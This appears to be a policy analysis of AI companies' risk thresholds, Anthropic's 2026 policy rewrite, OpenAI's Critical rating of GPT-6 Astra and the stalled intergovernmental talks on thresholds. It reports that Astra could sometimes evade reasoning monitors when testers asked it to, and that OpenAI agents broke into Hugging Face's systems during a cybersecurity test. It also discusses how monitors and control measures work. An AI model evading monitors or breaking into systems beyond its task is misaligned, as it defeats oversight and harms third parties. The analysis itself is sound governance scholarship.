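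| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond 2021 tools, in creating a known threat | Capability | Sufficient safeguards before deployment | At the Critical level, stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Capability, with reference to expected harm | Mitigation, with a safety case for approval | No broad deployment without approval |
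| Meta, February 2025 | Uniquely enables a scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome | Ability to enable a scenario | Restrict access to a few experts | Stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | Test score | Bring the rate down before deployment | None for development |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Capability | Appropriate safeguards before deployment | None for development |
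| Microsoft, February 2025 | Rates high or critical for help with weapons | Capability | Further review and safeguards before deployment | Pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate the risk |

None of these thresholds is a quantified acceptable-risk level.

Despite their similar wording, the thresholds differ in what they compare a model with and how much help it must give. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so helpful models released since then do not make a new one look safer. Amazon compares its models with whatever is publicly available. If a rival releases a dangerous model, an equally capable Amazon model may offer little extra help and stay below the threshold. Amazon also requires that a novice be able to make and use a weapon "reliably", while OpenAI requires only "meaningful" help in creating one. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1 per cent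 to 10 per cent might exceed OpenAI's threshold but fall well short of Amazon's.

### How the companies explained their choices

In Seoul, the companies agreed that they should explain how they chose their thresholds. They have mostly explained which dangers they chose, and have said much less about why they set the limits where they did.

OpenAI's five criteria, for example, give a reason to track biological weapons and to leave other subjects out. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion, which it now handles through other policies, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. But the criteria give no reason why risk becomes unacceptable when a novice gets "meaningful" help, rather than slightly less or more.

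Meta's scenarios go further by connecting a capability to an outcome step by step. Anthropic describes its imagined attackers in some detail and publishes its reasons whenever it changes a threshold. It also acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed.

The companies could explain their capability thresholds more fully by calculating them from a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues had proposed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a calculation. They could fairly reply that nobody knows the inputs, such as how many people would attempt an attack. But even a rough calculation would let biologists and security agencies challenge each input, which they cannot do with a word like "significantly".

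### Anthropic's 2026 revision and the promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was the best-known halt rule. The May 2025 version of its policy still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

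Anthropic defends the change on competitive grounds, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

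Anthropic divided its policy into plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as specifying the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable at each capability level. In the new policy, Anthropic still describes what would keep catastrophic risk low, but mostly as recommendations for the industry.

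The gap between the two parts is widest for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states and restrain their own insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but does not claim that these measures will be enough.

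Two promises to delay remain, in an appendix on competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
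- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries Anthropic. The first promise may seldom apply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The appendix has mattered more since that month, when Anthropic determined, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met the threshold for automated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

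In place of the broader promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on how little Anthropic adds to the risk that other companies already create, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see the withheld parts and publish an assessment.

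The public could learn more about risk from these duties than from the old policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. But the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words rather than numbers. One is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely". Even if Anthropic put a number on every such claim, the policy sets no maximum, so the company could go ahead at any level of risk if its leaders thought the benefits were large enough.

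How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a member of Anthropic's staff writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the rewrite corrected a false impression that the company had bound itself. But the promise still had some force, because Anthropic would have had to break it or publicly withdraw it to go ahead without the required safeguards. The company withdrew the promise in February 2026.

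The new policy also fits poorly with the Seoul promise to halt. Anthropic may now proceed with a model when the absolute risk across the industry is high, if its own contribution is small enough and the benefits are large enough. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets companies consider "other relevant risk factors" when defining a threshold, and that these might include rivals' behaviour. On that reading, a risk that was intolerable when Anthropic was ahead could become tolerable once a competitor caught up.

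Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in version 3.1. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called a full halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. It also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No security incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz, and Amodei was willing to extend it. The decision suggests that a company can slow down without a binding rule, even in a close race. It was also entirely at Anthropic's discretion, since no published level of risk required the delay, and none must be reached before training starts.

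## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

Since the Seoul summit, companies have had to apply their capability thresholds to models they wanted to sell. In 2025, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released a model without knowing whether it had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, and each treated its model as though it had. In 2026, OpenAI declared that two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had crossed its highest threshold for cybersecurity, and it released both.

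### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. Evaluators had found that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, but Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards.

Under the company's policy at the time, that doubt was enough to require the higher safeguards, which applied if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not established that it was sufficiently far below one. This is a sensible burden of proof, because a company that has to act only once it has proved a model dangerous can put off acting by testing less. Under Anthropic's rule, a model that the company had barely tested would get the higher safeguards.

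Earlier Claude models had level 2 protections. Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. For Opus 4, it added classifiers to screen requests and answers about such weapons, and raised its security to a standard meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic started work on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards before it had a model that needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company believed that models in the near future were increasingly likely to. Anthropic therefore had the safeguards in place when it released Claude Opus 4. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under ASL-2.

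### ChatGPT Agent and the "High" rating for biology

OpenAI faced much the same question two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given a product that rating. It conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High, and described the decision as a precaution.

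On OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, ChatGPT Agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released without the rating. The change therefore seems to reflect greater caution about ambiguous evidence at least as much as a jump in ability. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, but OpenAI had not established this.

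The rating activated safeguards: training to refuse requests with both peaceful and harmful uses, classifiers and monitors that run all the time, and a process for acting against users who break the rules. OpenAI released the product with these in place. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way and again reported that it lacked definitive evidence.

More than a year of further testing gave mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with that model and later extended to related models, lists four biology tests and the score on each that would suggest High capability. In one, models have to spot errors in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI set the score at 36.4 per cent because that was the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, passed the set score on two tests and fell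 short on the other two, one of them by less than a percentage point, but OpenAI still treated it as High.

By then the rating had become routine. OpenAI also gave it to GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the family, and released Sol and Luna with the safeguards it had used for their predecessors.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI's Critical level is more serious because the company's framework sets conditions on developing such a model as well as on releasing it. A model can reach this level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

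On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached this level.

The evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data, so it built a version from more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better on that version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to compromise a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours. It needed 29 hours to compromise a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections,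 and another 12 hours to compromise the official release.

Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult class. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that finding, and the word "many" in its definition, to argue that Astra was still just below the threshold, but it did not.

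#### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified sufficient safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls it was introducing, such as isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of its reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour.

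A security incident also caused some of the delay to Astra, so the threshold does not account for all of it. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's, and then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarted the main one on 28 August, and was still holding back a few small experiments on 1 September.

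Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on when the halt rule took effect. In 2025, the company treated a model as High when it was unsure. If it had applied the same principle to Astra, the rule would have required a halt on 7 August. It could reply that the controls it announced that day were the specification. If the rule applied only from the formal finding on 1 September, the safeguards already existed and there was nothing left to halt.

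On 1 September, OpenAI published a general standard for Astra's safeguards. They had to "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model's most dangerous abilities, and quickly detect and contain any harmful action the model took on its own. The public learned of this standard in the same announcement in which OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release.

The safeguards themselves were extensive:

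- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and made it stricter still with accounts that looked risky.
- Automated monitors checked conversations for misuse, and others read the model's reasoning and actions so that they could pause work that seemed unauthorised.
- OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for vetted users.

In OpenAI's tests, the model built working demonstrations of software flaws in 2.4 per cent of tasks under ordinary access and 92 per cent under the access that vetted defenders receive. Much of the remaining risk therefore depends on how well OpenAI chooses those users and protects their accounts.

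OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the company first found that it could not rule out the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The public received a summary of the report the leaders relied on.

OpenAI disclosed some weaknesses. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI also warns in the system card that a monitor may miss misbehaviour or step in only after the damage has happened. Six days after the release, the company added a note that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable.

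### The British test of the Astra models

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI rated it Critical at launch. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) published an outside test of both models.

The AI Security Institute and the security firm SpecterOps had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier test networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says this one had no intentionally planted way in.

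Both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
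| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access inside the network than the institute intended, though no login details. The network was also smaller than a typical company's, according to 陈 (2026) in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, a Chinese news report. The test therefore does not show that the models could escape detection on a real network or do lasting damage there.

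Even so, the institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It regarded the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Testing a model with its safeguards off can help establish that it has crossed a capability threshold, but not that it was safe to release, because that depends on how well the safeguards work. To assess the safeguards, the public has mainly OpenAI's own judgment, along with some outside testing that OpenAI arranged. For instance, four private firms tried to get past the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

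One company's safeguards also cannot contain the danger for long. The National Cyber Security Centre, drawing on the institute's work, estimates that models anyone can download trail the best models by four to six months, as 陈 reports. Attackers could have models with similar abilities in 2027, with any safeguards removed. The delay gives defenders time to repair their systems, but OpenAI's threshold limits only the risk that OpenAI adds.

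### Whether thresholds stop models

In all three episodes, the threshold triggered safeguards and the company then released the model. The closest any of them came to stopping was OpenAI's temporary pause of some work on Astra.

This is compatible with the Seoul commitments, under which a severe risk is intolerable only "unless adequately mitigated". On that reading, a threshold resembles the height at which a building must have a sprinkler system. The rule works if every tall building has sprinklers, however many are built. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises OpenAI on these grounds. It calls the decision to rate ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence a model for other developers, though it leaves open whether the framework will prevent misuse.

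There is also a good practical argument for this approach. If a company had to abandon an expensive model for crossing a threshold, it would have a strong incentive to find that the model had not crossed it. Because crossing only meant adding safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI could act on a suspicion. OpenAI could even declare that Astra had crossed the threshold when an outside tester's results gave it some room to argue otherwise.

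Sceptics can argue that companies change their thresholds whenever a model reaches them. Nine months after it activated ASL-3, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the same month that it found it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Its High level for biology had once sounded like an emergency, but within about a year it was routine for models on sale.

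The record supports part of that complaint. OpenAI used the same two conditions for Critical in August and September and found that Astra met them, so it did not change the definition to allow the model's release. OpenAI did retire two biology tests around the time of Astra's release, but Astra did not avoid a Critical rating in biology because of this change. It had scored far below the threshold on both retired tests, and it also fell short on the four that OpenAI used instead.

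The standard for safeguards remained flexible. Anthropic had described its ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them. OpenAI had left the safeguards for its Critical level unspecified in 2025 and decided what would suffice only when Astra was nearly ready to sell, which is when a company has the strongest incentive to judge its safeguards adequate. They may well have been adequate. But when a company decides this late and on its own, outsiders have little reason to believe it would have accepted that its safeguards were inadequate.

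None of the companies' published explanations for the three releases includes a numerical estimate of residual risk. Such an estimate would have made the decisions easier to check. OpenAI's account of Astra comes closest to providing the information needed for one. It describes catastrophic scenarios, including an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences, and reports many test results, but it does not estimate how likely any scenario is with the safeguards in place.

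On a set of requests designed to trick models into giving cybersecurity help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent and Astra refused 91.5 per cent, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent. (The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the requests were meant to defeat earlier models, and it leaves out the monitors that would catch some of the requests the model doesn't refuse.) But Astra is also a more capable hacker. The risk from such requests would fall by more than half if each answer that got through were twice as dangerous as one from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would double if each were ten times as dangerous. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much more dangerous Astra's answers are, so the refusal rates alone don't show whether the risk went up or down.

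## The Seoul ministers' promise and the summits that followed

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies announced their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals to consider before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Governments did not agree on a threshold in Paris, at the New Delhi summit a year later, or in the meetings between the American and Chinese presidents in 2026.

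### What the ministers signed

The signatories included the home government of every company that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before, except Zhipu AI. China, Zhipu AI's home country, attended in person and took part in the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it did not sign. The companies had agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments had joined. An agreement among the 27 countries would therefore have put no pressure on Zhipu AI.

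Four paragraphs of the statement matter for thresholds. In paragraph 1.2, the ministers acknowledge their role in identifying thresholds, alongside companies, civil society, academics and other countries. They also suggest factors to consider when assessing a model's risks, such as its abilities and tendencies, its safeguards, how people might use or misuse it, and its reach. The list doesn't mention the probability of harm or the number of people a model might kill, although "other relevant risk factors" could include both.

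In the same paragraph, the ministers recognise their role in creating frameworks to manage the risks of models that are "commercially or publicly available". A model that a company uses only internally falls outside that description, and this gap matters more now than it did in 2024. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra nearly a month before releasing it.

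Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 name two dangers. A model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorists, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It could also evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Both are capabilities, although the ministers also mention a model's "propensity" to evade oversight. They don't specify how many deaths would make a risk severe or how likely the deaths would have to be. They also leave out cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Meta both cover in their frameworks.

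The promise comes near the end, in paragraph W3, where the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the level of risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. The first task could have produced a risk threshold and the second a capability threshold. Governments could then have used one to work out the other, as Koessler and colleagues proposed for companies that summer.

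The ministers promised very little. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which they could have fulfilled without adopting any of the proposals. They did not name anyone to write the drafts or set a date for adopting a threshold. The British government described the result more strongly in its press release, saying that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that countries would work together to "set" them. In their statement, the ministers wrote only of identifying thresholds and did not call them shared.

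The statement contains none of the four elements of a quantified level of acceptable risk. The ministers attached no consequence to crossing a threshold, whereas the companies had promised to halt in extreme cases.

### Why a severe risk may still be tolerable

The ministers and the companies also described different limits. The companies promised to say when a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", while the ministers wanted to find the point at which a risk would be severe without mitigation. A risk that passes the ministers' limit calls for safeguards, and it becomes intolerable only if those safeguards are inadequate.

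The hypothetical pathogen model shows the difference. If anyone can download the model and there is no vaccine, it adds 1 in 100 a year to the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people. If governments had defined anything above 1 in 500 a year as severe, the model would need safeguards. Access controls would cut the risk to 1 in 1,000 a year, and a vaccine stockpile would cut it further, to 1 in 25,000. But the threshold applies only to the risk before safeguards, so it would not settle whether the company could release the model with access controls alone or had to wait for the vaccine.

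A definition of "severe" would still have been useful, because the companies' commitments lacked one. With a public definition, an outsider could have argued that a particular model needed safeguards even if its developer disagreed.

Governments would also have had to decide whose mitigations to leave out when assessing a model's risk. These could include a company's controls on access to its model and a government's stockpile of vaccines. If assessments take existing stockpiles as given, the same model could pose a severe risk in a country without one but not in a country that has one.

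### What experts wanted

In the months before Paris, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere asked experts how AI thresholds should work. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of them rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some questions.

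| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments and AI companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
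| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The last two statements in the table were the least popular of the 98. The experts therefore disliked the Seoul arrangement, in which companies set their own thresholds, even as a temporary measure. This was probably because they worried about conflicts of interest, which they rated 1.54 as a problem in setting thresholds. The ministers' plan to work with companies, civil society and academics was much closer to the panels that the experts favoured.

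The experts were less sure that thresholds should be quantitative. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. The statements covered how thresholds should work but did not propose a figure for acceptable risk, so the survey could not show whether the experts would have agreed on one. They gave similar, lukewarm support to three ways of finding a figure: asking experts (0.63), borrowing from other dangerous industries (0.61), and weighing costs against benefits (0.59).

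They were also unwilling to let a risk estimate determine whether a company may release a model. Their average response to a strict rule against deploying any system over a risk threshold was exactly zero. This question was not among the five that divided the experts most, which suggests that the average does not hide two opposing camps. Schuett and colleagues think the main reason for the result is that current methods for estimating risk are unreliable. The experts strongly preferred that a company examine such a system further before deploying it (an average of 1.49).

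The experts were more willing to attach a firm consequence to capabilities. They agreed that a developer should pause if its model exceeds a capability threshold and it can't find adequate safeguards (0.83). The Seoul commitments contain roughly the same rule. This agreement also suggests that governments could have found expert support for a common capability threshold that triggers a halt, even without agreeing on a probability.

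People from the private sector, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, were neutral on whether capability thresholds should follow from a level of unacceptable risk (−0.08), while everyone else tended to agree (0.70). They also agreed less strongly that companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33 for the others).

The survey has some weaknesses as a guide for governments. Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. They also ran an online consultation, open to anyone, with 45 participants. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

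Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 possible safety measures. Many of the experts supported having third parties, rather than companies, set the thresholds for intolerable risk. This is consistent with the OECD survey, in which experts rejected both companies and governments as sole judges, since a third party could be a regulator, a standards body or a panel.

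The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, helped run a much larger consultation for the French hosts of the Paris summit. It gathered responses from more than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 organisations. The organisers asked broadly how AI could serve the public good, so the answers are better evidence of which issues people cared about than of how much risk they would accept.

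Schuett and colleagues published their results in August 2025, six months after the summit for which the ministers had wanted proposals.

### Paris, February 2025

Thresholds did come up in Paris, at a session the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD organised during the summit. Participants came from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the European Union's AI Office, the risk-assessment group SaferAI and elsewhere. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* (2025) describes the discussion but reports no agreed threshold.

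Much of the discussion was about whether AI could have something like aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Some participants saw two obstacles. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there are few past accidents to learn from, and people can use the same model for so many purposes that it is hard to list everything that might go wrong. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers and regulators began to discuss thresholds.

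That reply is somewhat persuasive. A regulator can set a limit before it has good data and refine its estimates later, and Concorde's regulators relied partly on guesswork. But they had an accident rate to start from, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI-assisted biological attacks.

Participants also found it hard to translate between risk and capability, which a company would need to do to work out which abilities push the risk past a limit. They warned that any threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can make that judgement look like a technical finding. This is a good reason to debate the number in public, but the warning applies at least as much to a word like "severe", where the judgement is even harder to see.

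The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The companies had given at least a general answer to that question in Seoul nine months earlier.

The summit's official text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, contains no threshold either. About 60 countries signed it, including China. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them, but did not take up the ministers' plan. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had sent the summit a proposal to state acceptable risk as a probability of harm.

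The United States, which had more leading AI developers than any other country, and Britain, which had done the most to put thresholds on the agenda, both signed in Seoul but refused to sign in Paris. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

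### New Delhi, February 2026

Campaigners called for international red lines at the United Nations in September 2025, but thresholds did not return to the agenda of the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. That summit emphasized spreading the benefits of AI to more countries.

More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. They called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed several voluntary initiatives, but they set no threshold and did not revive the Seoul plan. Leading developers made new voluntary commitments at the summit on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but neither concerns how much risk is acceptable.

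The declaration had far more signatories than the Seoul statement, but it contained less about severe risks.

### The United States and China in 2026

The American and Chinese governments, which together oversee most of the leading developers, also began to discuss AI risks with each other. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing talks on AI guardrails ended without a signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

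By the time of the Washington meeting, the companies had begun to call for restraint. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's work. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Altman's view that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk.

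A threshold that applied in both countries could in principle have eased that worry, because each side would have had to slow down at the same point. The public debate that month included an estimate from a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who, according to ABC News, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10 per cent. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1 in 95 a year, or roughly a thousand times the basic safety level that Britain's nuclear regulator uses for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The estimate includes a harm, a probability and a period, but it is one person's view of the risk, not a limit on it, and it doesn't require any action unless someone decides what level is too high.

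Trump ruled out any such decision before the talks began. He expected no moves towards guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he said China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But officials had just held the first round of a dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

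At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to continue their dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the two agreements in nearly the same words. However, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence".

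Neither agreement contains a threshold, which would require a developer to act before something goes wrong. Governments would use a hotline afterward, for example after an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, when it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

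The dialogue may still lead to something closer to the Seoul plan. On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). To apply a common capability threshold, governments would need comparable tests and would also have to agree on which score should stop a release.

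In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not start a major military operation without human involvement. He also said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). This is the firmest limit on AI that the two leaders are known to have discussed, but it resembles a red line more than a risk threshold because it governs who makes a decision and would apply however small the chance of harm. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

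### Why governments have not set a threshold

One explanation is that the science was not ready. The experts in the OECD survey agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk was a problem (1.23), and participants in Paris gave specific reasons for it. This explains the lack of a probability well, but it is less convincing for capabilities, which the ministers had also promised to define. Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both described the kind of help with biological weapons that would require stronger safeguards. Participants in Paris noticed that companies' frameworks already focused on similar dangers. Governments could have started from that common ground, although they would have had to settle differences such as whether to compare a model with the tools of 2021 or with those available today.

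Politics also changed when Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. His administration would not sign the summit's statement, even though it set no thresholds, so the other countries probably could not have persuaded it to accept a limit on American models. But the ministers had not agreed on a threshold in the eight months between the Seoul summit and his inauguration either.

Competition with China is a longer-lasting reason. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". A government that accepts a limit must trust its rival to observe it too. The experts' most popular demand was that outsiders be able to verify thresholds, and neither government is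 likely to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories. Competition better explains why the two countries have no deal than what happened after Seoul, because China had not signed the ministers' statement and the 27 countries could have gone ahead without it.

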